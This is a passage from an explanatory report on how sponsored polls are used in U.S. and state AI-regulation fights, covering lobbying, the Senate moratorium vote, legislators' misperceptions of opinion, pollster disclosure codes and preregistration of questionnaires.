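Sponsors often care more about showing a poll to legislators than to the public. A lobbyist can use one to persuade an undecided legislator that constituents want a bill. A legislator who already supports the bill can answer critics by citing the same poll as evidence that the public agrees. The lobbyist can also use it to warn a legislator who opposes the bill that voters will punish them.

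These uses require different evidence. An undecided legislator needs an accurate measure of opinion in their own district. A legislator who wants political cover can use almost any favorable number. A threat that a legislator will lose votes is credible only if voters care enough about the issue to change their vote, which is the hardest thing for a poll to show.

### Persuasion, cover and threats in the AI debate

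AIPI uses its battleground polls mostly to persuade legislators, with a hint of threat. In January 2026, it polled 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts, and in February it polled 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. AIPI's *New Polling* reports that 81% of each group preferred regulatory guardrails on AI, while 8% in the House districts and 6% in the Senate states wanted no regulation. The announcement quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, AIPI's sister lobbying group, calling for legislation "now."

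Polling only in close races makes the results more interesting to politicians but hardly seems to change the numbers. In the Senate states, 55% of respondents were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth. AIPI's national poll in June found 56% and 18%.

AIPI announced one combined result for the ten House districts. If it interviewed equal numbers in each, it had about 283 people per district, with a margin of error of about ±6 points before any allowance for weighting. District results would be precise enough to show whether a district had a majority for guardrails, and a representative would learn more from them than from the combined one. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff in which 76% of those in Democratic offices and 86% in Republican ones said constituents'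 opinion was very or extremely important to their advice. For national opinion, the figures were 20% and 33%.

In August 2024, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the California Assembly's privacy committee, used polling to promote four AI bills, including one on digital replicas of dead people and one on algorithmic discrimination. In KQED's *AI Regulation Still in the Mix as California Legislature Returns to Session*, she said that lawmakers and the public were already on board and added, "This is polling at astronomical rates." She didn't name a poll. KQED, a public broadcaster, cited one from Pew, in which 67% of Americans familiar with chatbots worried more that regulation wouldn't go far enough than that it would go too far.

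That result doesn't show whether voters wanted any particular bill. The same general support for regulation applied to both the digital replicas bill, which Newsom signed that September, and the discrimination bill, which never got a final vote.

The Tech Oversight Project made the clearest threat. In May 2026, its pollster, PPP, surveyed 866 likely voters in Jay Obernolte's California district and 637 in Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district, and the group published the results on June 4. In Obernolte's district, 58% opposed what the group called his efforts to weaken California's chatbot laws, and 53% said they would be less likely to back a candidate who supported watering down such protections. In Trahan's district, the figures were 71% and 66%.

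"Less likely" answers are a poor measure of lost votes. If 40% of voters in a district would never vote for the incumbent, most of them may still answer "less likely" to express disapproval, even though the incumbent loses no votes. Results among people who voted for the incumbent last time would be more useful, but the group's press release gives only overall results. If the questions used the word "weaken," the "less likely" share is probably too high, since few people want weaker protections.

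The group also reported that 51% of those polled in Trahan's district had serious concerns about her support for policies backed by the technology executives who fund Trump's campaign and ballroom. Trahan is a Democrat, so the question looks like a test of an attack line for a Democratic primary.

Trahan's position later moved toward the group's. The bill that she and Obernolte introduced in July left state protections for minors alone, and in November she called for letting states exceed the federal standard. The polls may have helped, but she was under other pressure too. The Tech Oversight Project had also organized more than 40 groups to urge her to reject any deal that included state AI laws, and 203 state legislators had announced their opposition (Office of Senator Mike Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*). By November, Democrats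 had won the House, which gave her less reason to compromise.

### A compilation for lawmakers

Advocates can also use polls they didn't pay for. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, lists 24 sets of results in its memo *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). In the subtitle, it warns legislators who side with the industry that they are "on the wrong side of public opinion." An earlier web version, *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, listed 17 and was aimed at the proposals to override state laws through the defense bill and an executive order.

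The memo probably works better as political cover for friendly legislators than as the threat it appears to be, because it saves their staff from having to look for figures. It draws on independent pollsters such as Gallup, Pew and Quinnipiac, but also includes five AIPI results and one from ITIF, the think tank that attacked Blue Rose's polling. Public Citizen usually names both the polling firm and the sponsor, which some news stories don't do. But it credits a survey of parents only to Echelon Insights, although the link leads to the National Parents Union, an advocacy group.

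Public Citizen says its findings are consistent across "dozens of polls conducted over the past decade," but the oldest poll in its memo is from December 2021. The findings are consistent partly because the memo leaves out TechNet's polls, which found large majorities for a single national policy. The memo reports that voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. That winter, Annenberg's random-sample survey asked which should take the lead and found nearly the same ratio in favor of the federal government. The questions differ, but a legislator who had only the memo would get a misleading picture of opinion on preemption.

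### Who cites polls in public

Sponsors constantly cite their polls, but officials seldom name one in public statements about AI bills. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, cited no voter poll in its August 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047 (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). It did cite its own survey, in which 60% of small businesses believed AI would help them. That survey is also sponsored research, but it measured businesses' views of AI, not of the bill.

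The Chamber also pointed out that it shared many of the concerns of Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two California Democrats in Congress. Objections from fellow Democrats may protect a Democratic governor from criticism over a veto better than any poll. Newsom didn't mention polls in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, without considering whether anyone would use them in high-risk settings.

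Public documents show that officials prefer to give reasons other than polls, but they can't show how often lobbyists bring polls to private meetings or whether a legislator who never mentions a poll has one in mind.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

The Senate's vote in July 2025 to remove the ten-year block on state AI laws could easily be seen as a success for sponsored polls. Common Sense Media published its poll against the block on May 29, as the Senate took up the bill. It cited the poll again in *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*, a release about a petition. The first result in the release was that more than four in five voters agreed with the poll's most one-sided statement, not that 59% opposed the block itself. The Institute for Family Studies published its own poll in June, and the business news site PYMNTS cited it when describing the measure as "broadly unpopular."

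After the vote, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads a technology policy organization, said the result reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters and legislators in both parties, according to News From The States. Senator Maria Cantwell, who led the effort to strike the moratorium along with Senator Ed Markey, instead credited opposition from 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress in the Senate Commerce Committee's release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The release from Markey's office, *After Weeks of Markey Raising the Alarm, Senate Strikes AI Moratorium* (2025), has nearly the same passage, and neither release cites a poll.

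The margin is also misleading. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the provision, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Perrigo and Chow (2025), in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*, name three who resisted it: Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. A fourth, Susan Collins, joined Blackburn in offering the amendment to strip it, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The other Republicans gave up on the provision once it clearly lacked the votes. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it, after 4 a.m., and someone with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo and Chow that his vote may have been a mistake.

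Paul told Privacy Daily that he opposed the moratorium because he disliked "the federal government telling the states what to do," whatever the issue (*Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal*, 2025).

Blackburn is the best test of whether the polls mattered, because she changed her mind. Days before the vote, she agreed with Ted Cruz, who led the push for the provision, to shorten the block to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's rights over their own image and voice. Advocates on both sides objected. A coalition of 140 mostly left-leaning groups argued that vague standards would let companies challenge almost any state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the exemptions covered only laws that did not place a "disproportionate burden" on AI. Cantwell's office circulated that complaint in the Senate Commerce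 Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, said he had called Blackburn. She then abandoned the deal and co-sponsored the amendment to remove the entire provision.

Public opinion can't have changed much in those few days. The polls also covered the ten-year version rather than her compromise, which protected the children's laws that Common Sense Media's respondents cared most about. Pressure from organized groups and political allies explains her reversal much better. In floor remarks reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senator partly blamed "outside interests" for the provision's failure.

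Some of those groups had a more direct way to pressure senators than a poll. The civil liberties organization ACLU (2025) told senators on June 30 that it would score the vote, meaning it would count the vote in its ratings of them. A senator knows that a bad score will appear in future campaign material, whereas a poll shows only that voters might mind.

The polls could still have made the decision easier. The Institute for Family Studies had found that Trump's own voters disliked the provision, which made it less risky for a Republican to oppose the tech industry and part of Trump's main bill. Nothing in the public record shows that any senator reasoned this way.

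### How badly officials misjudge opinion

Polls can influence legislators because many legislators don't know what their constituents think. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 survey responses from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked each politician what percentage of their district would agree with various policies, then compared the answers with an academic survey that had 56,200 respondents in 2014.

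Politicians in both parties thought their districts were more conservative than they were. On average, they estimated support for same-sex marriage at 49.6% when it was 56.6%. On background checks for gun buyers, the average error was about 36 points. Republicans made larger errors, even in districts where the Democratic candidate also answered the survey. Faulty polling can't be the whole explanation, because two candidates who describe the same district differently can't both be right. Republican citizens were more likely to contact legislators at the time, and Broockman and Skovron suggest that the politicians were judging by the people they heard from.

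About a fifth of the politicians invited in 2014 responded, and most of the issues were prominent social ones. The conservative lean may also be specific to that period. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Alexander Furnas discussed his finding that unelected elites, such as officials, lobbyists and journalists, tend to assume the public shares their own views, whatever those views are.

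Congressional staff, who advise members on how to vote, also misjudge constituents' opinions. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 chiefs of staff and other senior aides in August 2016. More than 80% said that constituents' opinions or communications were very or extremely important to their advice. Yet 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

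Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups were less accurate. This is only a correlation, and lobbyists may spend more time with offices that already agree with them. The response rate was 9.6%, so the aides who answered may not be typical, though they resembled the full group on most measures the researchers could check.

Neither survey asked about AI. If politicians misjudge opinion on guns, which pollsters have asked about for decades, they probably do no better on AI bills that few voters have heard of. A sponsored poll could correct such an error or replace it with another. Furnas's finding suggests a further problem, because officials who already assume the public agrees with them can pick the poll that confirms it. On preemption, TechNet's poll supported one side and the Tech Oversight Project's supported the other.

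### Experiments with real legislators

Two teams have tested whether polling data changes what legislators do, and they got different answers. In the first experiment, described in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals, including a one-time tax rebate, before a special legislative session in 2008. They then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

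Random selection makes this strong evidence that the survey results changed votes. But it comes from one session in one state, whose legislature has 112 members, so at most 56 people received the results. The subject was also obscure enough that most legislators probably had no fixed position on it.

Legislators talk to each other, so some in the comparison group may have learned about the results too, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2015) reanalyzed the data to allow for this and estimated that the total effect was about twice as large. He later found a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally close ideologically, and concluded in a correction (Coppock 2016) that there wasn't enough evidence that the information had spread. The correction doesn't affect Butler and Nickerson's own result.

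The second test was much larger. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 state legislators to use a website showing what their constituents thought. An earlier draft of the paper describes the first of their two experiments, which covered eight well-known issues, such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. Each legislator got data on four of them, chosen at random. Some got results for their own district, while others got only results for their broad region of the country, as a placebo.

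Kalla and Porter sent three rounds of emails and made phone calls, but only 11% of legislators logged in (14% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans). In the second experiment, 2.3% logged in. Two weeks after the last invitation in the first experiment, a researcher with no visible connection to the project surveyed the legislators who had logged in.

| Data the legislator got on an issue | Average error in estimating district opinion | Own position matched a clear district majority | Expected vote matched a clear district majority |
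|---|---|---|---|
| Own district | 17.5 points | 79% | 81% |
| Region only | 15.8 points | 83% | 83% |
| None | 17.9 points | 79% | 82% |

None of the differences is larger than chance could produce. Legislators who had seen their own district's opinion were no better at estimating it. Only 22% of those who logged in, about 57 people, answered the follow-up survey. The experiment could reliably detect only a reduction in error of about 40% or more, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

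The results of the two experiments are compatible if polls matter most when legislators haven't yet taken sides. Legislators in New Mexico learned about one unfamiliar proposal shortly before voting on it. The legislators in Kalla and Porter's experiment had taken positions on abortion and health care long before, and had no upcoming vote that the data would help them decide. The best argument that polls could influence AI policy is that most AI bills are more like the New Mexico rebate, because they are unfamiliar and don't divide the parties neatly.

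Both experiments used academic polls, however, and Kalla and Porter stressed that theirs had no partisan or interest-group sponsor. Nobody seems to have tested whether legislators respond to a poll from an organization that wants their vote, but a survey experiment by Henderson and colleagues provides a hint. Congressional aides gave less weight to letters with similar wording, apparently because these suggested an organized campaign. They also rated letters from a large local company's employees as more representative of public opinion than letters from members of a citizens' group, by 2.62 to 1.94 on a four-point scale. If aides treat polls the same way, a company's poll might get more credit than an advocacy group's, regardless of the quality of the questions.

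Lobbyists probably gain an advantage by delivering polls in person. Nearly nine in ten legislators left free, neutral data unread, but a lobbyist can show one a page of figures during a meeting. Henderson and colleagues also found that congressional offices rarely poll on policy, and one chief of staff said his office couldn't afford to. A sponsor who pays for a district poll may therefore be offering the only district figures available.

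### The veto, voters' priorities and campaign money

Favorable polls don't guarantee that an AI bill becomes law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though every poll except the California Chamber's found majority support for it. One veto can't show that polls have no influence, and his signing of SB 53 a year later could be a delayed effect. But it is hard to credit the polls with the difference, because SB 53 was weaker, faced less industry opposition, and drew on a report by an expert panel that Newsom set up after the veto.

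Legislators can also oppose a popular AI bill with little electoral risk, unless an opponent spends money to make it an issue. Nearly half of respondents in AIPI's July 2024 survey said a legislator's support for SB 1047 wouldn't affect their vote, and AI ranks low among voters' priorities.

Money also buys attention directly. According to research that Henderson and colleagues cite, congressional offices are more likely to accept a meeting, and to send someone more senior, when the constituents asking for it say they are donors. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tried to measure the effect of contributions on staff with a list experiment, which lets people admit to something awkward without saying so directly. One random group counts how many statements on a list apply to them, and another does the same with a list that adds the sensitive statement. The difference between the average counts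 estimates the share to whom the sensitive statement applies. By this method, about 45% of senior aides had changed their view of legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution. With only about 50 aides in each group, the true share could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

Axios has reported that a group backed by the AI industry planned to spend millions of dollars promoting its regulatory agenda, and Alex Bores lost his race for Congress after the industry made him a top target. His loss doesn't prove that the spending decided the race. But a legislator weighing an AI bill can compare that defeat with a poll in which most voters say they want guardrails, and there is not yet a comparable case of someone losing a seat for opposing guardrails.

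## What disclosure rules require and what they catch

The usual remedy for a slanted poll is disclosure. The polling firm publishes who paid for the poll, how it found respondents and what it asked them, and readers decide how much to trust the result. Professional bodies have written detailed disclosure rules, and some American states have laws on push polls. In the AI debate, published questionnaires have let outsiders catch several misleading claims. But sponsors still have many ways to slant a poll without breaking the professional bodies' rules, and those bodies can do little to a firm that breaks them.

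### AAPOR's code

AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which the American pollsters' association amended in June, binds the association's members. AAPOR expects other survey researchers to follow it too, but it can't make them. Members must publish the most important information along with the results, including:

- the sponsor, the firm that did the work and, if different, the original source of the money
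- the exact wording of the questions behind the reported results, and any earlier material likely to have influenced the answers
- the dates, the population and the number of interviews
- whether the sample was random or opt-in, and the name of the company that supplied it
- how they weighted the data and checked its quality

Members must provide other details, such as response rates and the number of people in each subgroup, within 30 days of a request. They are also expected to share anonymized data on request, though they can hold it back for up to a year.

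The code also covers clients' behavior indirectly. Members must tell clients what a public release should disclose. If a client distorts the data in public, the member must correct the distortion in a similar public forum. Differences of opinion about what the data mean don't necessarily count as distortions.

If someone complains, AAPOR's leadership can approve a formal investigation, and the member must then provide enough detail for another researcher to evaluate the study. The code itself lists no penalties. AAPOR runs a Transparency Initiative, which aims to encourage researchers to follow the code and help journalists and the public judge surveys. The initiative had 98 members in 2023, according to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia.

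### The British Polling Council

The British Polling Council's *Objects And Rules* apply only to member firms' research in the United Kingdom. Reports of a member's published political poll must name the client and give the dates, method, population, sample size and percentages. Within two working days, the firm must also post tables showing the questions in the order it asked them, every answer option and the weighting. For polls that support a commercial client's public relations, the firm can wait until someone asks for the details, unless the polls are likely to get wide publicity.

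A client may keep a poll private, but if the client or its agents publish part of it, the firm must disclose the poll as if it had always been public. The firm can still withhold unpublished results on unrelated topics, except any that "cast doubt on those that have been published." This is the most useful rule for advocates' polls because it covers questions the sponsor chose not to mention.

The rule could let a sponsor stay hidden by leaking a poll anonymously. In 2014, someone leaked a private poll of four Liberal Democrat constituencies to The Guardian. The polling firm, ICM, published its tables and described the client only as a member of the Liberal Democrats. According to the British Polling Council's *Statement concerning private polls*, the Council's officers decided that ICM need not say more, because nobody knew whether the client had leaked the poll. The Council's *Overview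 Of The Rules Of Disclosure* asks firms to put third-party leaks in context within two working days, but doesn't specify that they must name the client.

The rules also exempt a firm that is not responsible for designing the survey or the analysis and that weights the data as the client instructs. An advocacy group with its own survey staff could hire a firm on those terms.

When a firm and the council's officers can't settle a complaint, a panel of three, normally a pollster, a journalist and an academic, investigates it. The president can then propose probation, suspension or expulsion. The firm can ask for a vote of the full membership, and the other polling firms can overturn the penalty by a simple majority.

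Disclosure rules faced a serious test in September 2026, when Channel 4 News reported that Reform UK, a right-wing party, had commissioned three polls from the firm JL Partners, and that undercover journalists posing as a wealthy American donor had paid for them. The polls cost £32,500, according to Research Live's *News report on Reform donations prompts polling questions*, and two newspapers covered them without knowing of the party's role. *Two Reform UK officials resign amid donation breach reports* (Taha and Maass, 2026) covers the political fallout. Reform denied wrongdoing. JL Partners said that it knew the paying company had some relationship with Reform, but not the nature or extent of that relationship, and that it was confident in the results.

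The council said its rule on naming clients had clearly been breached. Seven weeks later, JL Partners was still on its list of members, according to *Farage knows what a poll is worth* (Monaghan, 2026). Monaghan cites a POLITICO report on a leaked meeting where the council's president warned that a legal challenge to a penalty could put officers' homes at risk. Another person at the meeting put the council's income at £4,000, and an organization with so little money can't easily expel a firm that might sue.

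Complaints can work when the firm cooperates. In March 2026, Reform's leader, Nigel Farage, accused YouGov of breaking the council's transparency rules over its headline figures, and YouGov agreed to publish more data, according to The Conversation's *Nigel Farage attacks YouGov over low polling figures* (2026). But no regulator enforces the council's rules. A House of Lords committee report notes that Britain bans publishing poll results during voting but otherwise has no formal regulation of political polling.

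### International guidelines and push-poll laws

The international associations ESOMAR and WAPOR share a *Guideline on Opinion Polls and Published Surveys*. According to WAPOR, it sets out what both researchers and "those publishing survey data" must make available. As written, that includes a sponsor's press release. But ESOMAR (2014) calls the guideline part of a self-regulatory framework, so it has no legal force over a trade association or campaign group that belongs to neither body. It also tells researchers to follow national laws and industry codes, which in the United States include AAPOR's. WAPOR (2021) updated its own code after reviewing AAPOR's.

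Push-poll laws do have legal force, but they cover much less. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* require anyone making a push-poll call to say "This is a paid political advertisement by" and name the sponsor, then identify the organization making the call. Under *Title 21-A, §1014-B. Push Polling*, a call counts only if it meets several conditions, including that the caller introduces a question about a candidate with an untrue statement and that the main purpose is to change or suppress the person's vote. An online poll about an AI bill would meet neither condition, however slanted its questions.

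A bill in Maine would have gone further by making callers name the sponsor at the start of research calls that mentioned a candidate in the run-up to an election. The survey industry objected that this would hurt genuine research, and a committee removed the parts that could have affected polling, according to the Insights Association's *Push Poll Bill in Maine Gets Fixed*. The experiments on sponsors' names suggest that the harm would have been small, at least in online surveys.

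A case in Maine also shows that a public authority can help identify a hidden sponsor. Voters in one state Senate district complained about negative calls and texts from an organization with a fictitious name and a dead-end phone number. The Wiscasset Newspaper's *Maine Ethics Commission investigates alleged illegal electioneering by Republican PACs* reports that the state ethics commission opened an investigation on September 30, and that Republican political committees acknowledged responsibility 16 days later. Commissioners had doubted that they could identify the source before the election. The Boothbay Register's *Pro-Republican negative campaign tactic results in ethics probe* explains that push polls are legal in Maine, so the case was about disclosure.

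### Seven items and three AI polls

The rules suggest a short checklist for any poll: the sponsor, the original funder, the dates, the source of the sample, the weighting, every question in order and every result. The last two items are stricter than AAPOR's code, which lets pollsters leave out questions they think had no influence on the reported results.

Three documents show how well polls meet the disclosure rules. Narrative Strategies (2026), a communications firm, surveyed 1,033 registered voters in June on technology and health care. Its document names no client, but communications firms commonly work for companies, so this is the closest of the three to an industry poll. The Tech Oversight Project, which wants stricter rules for technology companies, bought a question about data centers in a YouGov survey of 1,016 registered voters in December 2025. *Industry Regulation* (2026) reports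 YouGov's own survey of 1,116 adults in March.

| Item | Narrative Strategies | Tech Oversight Project | YouGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | In the title | In the title | In the title |
| Original funder | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample source | An unnamed online exchange | YouGov, without saying the panel is opt-in | YouGov's opt-in panel |
| Weighting | Variables listed, but not where the targets came from | Variables and sources | Variables and sources |
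| Every question in order | Numbered, in order | One question only | Three questions, with 73 "not reported" |
| Every result | All but the open-ended answers | For that question | For those three questions |

None of the documents mentions an original funder. AAPOR requires pollsters to name one only if it differs from the sponsor, so readers can't tell whether there was no separate funder or the pollster left it out. A line such as "no other organization funded this poll" would settle it.

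Leaving out the sample supplier also makes a poll harder to check. Narrative Strategies found that 30% of voters felt more excited than afraid about AI, while Pew found in June that only 9% of adults were more excited than concerned. "Afraid" is a stronger word than "concerned," which probably explains some of the gap. The online exchange Narrative Strategies used may also attract people who like technology, but outsiders can't check this because the exchange wasn't named. The AI Policy Institute did name its supplier, Cint.

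The two YouGov documents each disclose only part of a survey. The Tech Oversight Project's question came from an omnibus, a survey that carries questions for several clients at once. The published document numbers it 1 but doesn't show whether respondents had already answered other clients' questions on technology or energy bills. YouGov's own document discloses more, since it shows that 73 questions are missing, but readers still can't tell whether any of them mentioned AI before respondents said how much the government should regulate it (59% chose "much more" and 20% "somewhat more"). Under both AAPOR's code and the British rules, the polling firm decides which unpublished questions are relevant.

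YouGov gives enough detail for outsiders to check its margin of error. Pollsters usually account for weighting by multiplying the simple margin of error by √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the weights when their average is 1. YouGov reports s = 0.913, which turns a simple margin of ±2.9 points into the ±4 it publishes. But each respondent judged only some of the industries, and 683 people answered about AI, so the same calculation gives a margin of about ±5 points for the AI result.

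The document also states that each person saw 25 of 45 industries, but its table lists 42. About 620 people should have judged each industry if there were 45, and about 664 if there were 42. The top 11 industries in the table average 665 respondents, so the "45" is almost certainly a mistake, and YouGov doesn't appear to have withheld results for three industries.

Narrative Strategies states a margin of ±3.0 points "adjusted for weighting." The simple formula already gives ±3.05 for 1,033 people, and weighting can only widen the margin. Either the weights barely varied or the firm made no real adjustment. To its credit, the firm warns that a traditional margin doesn't strictly apply to a sample like this one.

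A poll can pass most of the checklist and still mislead. The Tech Oversight Project, which published its full wording, first told respondents that data centers had raised energy bills, polluted, and used billions in taxpayer money without creating many jobs. It then asked about a law that "forces Big Tech, not taxpayers," to pay the true cost. Support was 85%, and respondents had no "not sure" option. A careful reader of the disclosed wording would know to discount that figure, but not by how much.

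### What disclosure has caught

In AI polling, disclosure worked most clearly when comparing press releases with toplines exposed the misreported results on security standards (TechNet) and the economy (the Tech Oversight Project).

AAPOR's duty to correct clients' distortions seems to fit both cases, since each release misstated what respondents had agreed or disagreed with. The British rules are weaker here. Members should try to check "the accuracy of the polling figures" in a client's first publication. Both figures, 68% and 45%, were correct, so a firm could have checked them and missed the problem.

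The deadline for publishing a question's wording also matters. The California Chamber of Commerce released its SB 1047 question hours after the percentages appeared in the press. AAPOR's code calls for releasing the wording with the results. Under the British deadline of two working days, the Chamber could have withheld the question until after the Assembly had voted.

Naming the sponsor can't be the whole standard, because TechNet put its name on its release and still misstated a result. Alastair McCapra, who heads Britain's Chartered Institute of Public Relations, argues in The House's *The cost of concealment* (2026) that "selective emphasis is the ordinary craft of communications" and that the wrong lies in concealing the client. He is right that concealment is worse than selective emphasis.

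It is hard to find good evidence that more transparent pollsters are also more accurate. Even if a study found such a link, the reason might be that careful firms are more willing to disclose, in which case forcing careless ones to do so wouldn't improve their polls. Transparency and accuracy were also separate questions in the JL Partners case, where McCapra notes that nobody had suggested the polls were inaccurate.

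The British Polling Council requires its members' voting polls to carry a statement that, judging by recent general elections, a party's true support has a 9 in 10 chance of being within 4 points of the estimate. Polls on AI bills have no similar record from which to estimate their accuracy.

The better case for disclosure is that it makes polls checkable, as the fabricated election polls of August 2026 showed.

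### Simulated respondents

The biggest change to AAPOR's code in 2026 concerns AI-generated answers. These don't count as research participants, and pollsters who include them must identify them. According to AAPOR (2026), which summarized the changes before members voted, pollsters should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that is entirely AI-generated. Those who mix real and simulated answers must make clear that some didn't come from people, explain how the model produced its answers, and report how many people responded. Pollsters must also disclose other uses of AI, such as conducting interviews or cleaning data, and how humans checked the work.

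Heartland Forward called its simulated maternal health findings "polling," which would have broken at least the rule on names if the findings had come out after the change.

Simulating poll respondents with AI could be especially misleading on AI policy. Courtney Kennedy explains in Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. A simulated poll on an AI bill might therefore overstate the consensus that advocates like to announce.

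The British rules don't mention simulated respondents. Members must describe how they obtained interviews and any modeling they used, which should reveal a simulation, but nothing stops them from calling it a poll. After a meeting ran out of time, a member wrote in to raise AI in polling and what firms should disclose about the source of panel data, according to the British Polling Council's *AGM Minutes*.

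AAPOR's new rule also depends on pollsters knowing that AI produced the answers, and someone who uses bots to fill in opt-in surveys for money won't tell them. But the code requires firms to describe their checks for bots and duplicate entries, or to say that they made none.

### What the rules can't reach

Disclosure rules apply once someone releases a result, so they don't reveal polls that a sponsor keeps to itself. Even the British rule on findings that cast doubt has limited reach, because it leaves the judgment to the firm. A sponsor who gets an unfavorable result from one firm can also take the next poll to another, which may never learn of the first.

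The rules also bind the polling firm more tightly than the sponsor, who usually writes the press release. The British Polling Council describes disclosure as a responsibility shared by client and firm, but it can penalize only its members. AAPOR members must keep a client's information confidential unless the client agrees to release it, but they must also correct the client's public distortions. A firm that wants repeat business has a reason to treat a distortion as a difference of opinion. When an advocacy group runs its own polls, as AIPI does, there is no outside firm to correct it.

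Disclosure doesn't make a question fair. The British Polling Council's *Making A Complaint* explains that the council can't respond to complaints about question wording or sampling, because members meet its rules by publishing both. The council sends such complaints to the Market Research Society, but only some council members belong to the society.

Finally, disclosure helps only if someone reads it. Most state legislators ignored free data on their own voters' opinions, and newspaper readers have less reason to open the topline of a poll on AI. AAPOR now asks researchers to put disclosures where readers can find them without going through several documents or links. That should help reporters on deadline, but not people who see only the headline figure.

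## Preregistered, jointly written and split questionnaires

Three safeguards go further than disclosure. Preregistration limits what a sponsor can hide, joint drafting limits how far the sponsor can slant a question, and split ballots measure how much the wording changes the answers. Sponsors of AI polls have rarely used any of them.

### Filing the plan before the interviews

To preregister a poll, the sponsor files the questionnaire with a dated public registry before the first interview, along with the size and source of the sample, the weighting method and the question that will supply the headline. The sponsor also promises to publish every result by a set date. Anyone can then compare the published poll with the plan.

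Preregistering every poll stops a sponsor from running five and publishing only the most favorable, but with 1,000 people per poll, that selection would add only about 1.8 points of support. Naming the headline question in advance matters more, because results within one survey can differ far more widely, as with the 19-point gap on data centers. Fixing the weighting method in advance also stops the sponsor from choosing weights after seeing the answers. These steps take little extra work, since the sponsor has to make these decisions anyway.

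The best evidence that advance commitment works comes from registered reports, a format in which some scientific journals review the research plan before researchers collect any data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports reduce false positives and the tendency to publish only successes.

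Registration without a detailed plan seems to do much less. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result counts as statistically significant. Preregistered studies showed about as much p-hacking as the others, but those that also had a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. A polling registry that accepted entries such as "national survey on AI, 1,000 voters" would probably be just as ineffective.

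When a questionnaire is on file, outsiders can also count what a publication leaves out. *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2015) compared papers with their questionnaires, which the program that ran the experiments publishes. About 60% of the papers reported fewer outcomes than the questionnaire had measured, and 30% reported fewer experimental conditions. Advocates trying to pass a bill are unlikely to report their polls more completely than these academics reported their experiments.

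### Two countries that register election polls

Brazil requires polling firms to register any election poll meant for the public at least five days before releasing it. Under *Resolução nº 23.600* (2019) of the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, the country's top electoral court, the firm must file the full questionnaire, the sampling and weighting plan, the client, the price and a copy of the invoice. Anyone can look these up online, and news reports of the poll must include its registration number. TRE-MT, Mato Grosso's state electoral court, lists fines of R$53,205 to R$106,410 for releasing an unregistered poll.

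But the deadline depends on when the poll is released, not when the interviews take place, and a firm may file a questionnaire it has already used. A candidate could therefore run five polls and register only the most favorable one. Registering a poll doesn't oblige anyone to publish the results, although since 2024 firms have had to send the court a full report, which normally becomes public after the election.

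South Korea sets an earlier deadline. Pollsters must report an election survey two days before conducting it, according to the National Election Commission's *National Election Survey Deliberation Commission*. Surveys by registered parties and some news media are exempt. The advance reports also aren't public, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mass Text Messages to Supporters Whenever There Is a Nomination-Related Poll*. A useful registry for issue polls would combine Korea's early deadline with Brazil's public access.

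No sponsor of a poll on an AI bill appears to have preregistered it. The nearest case is the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that preregistered a national survey on AI safety, risks and regulation in 2023. For a 2021 survey, it filed its hypotheses and methods with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and posted the survey's code there. In 2024, it put its questions to 1,099 adults from the polling firm Ipsos and 1,510 from the online platform Prolific, so readers can see how much the source of respondents matters. These surveys show that preregistration is practical, but the institute wasn't using them to pass or defeat a particular bill.

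### What filing would have changed

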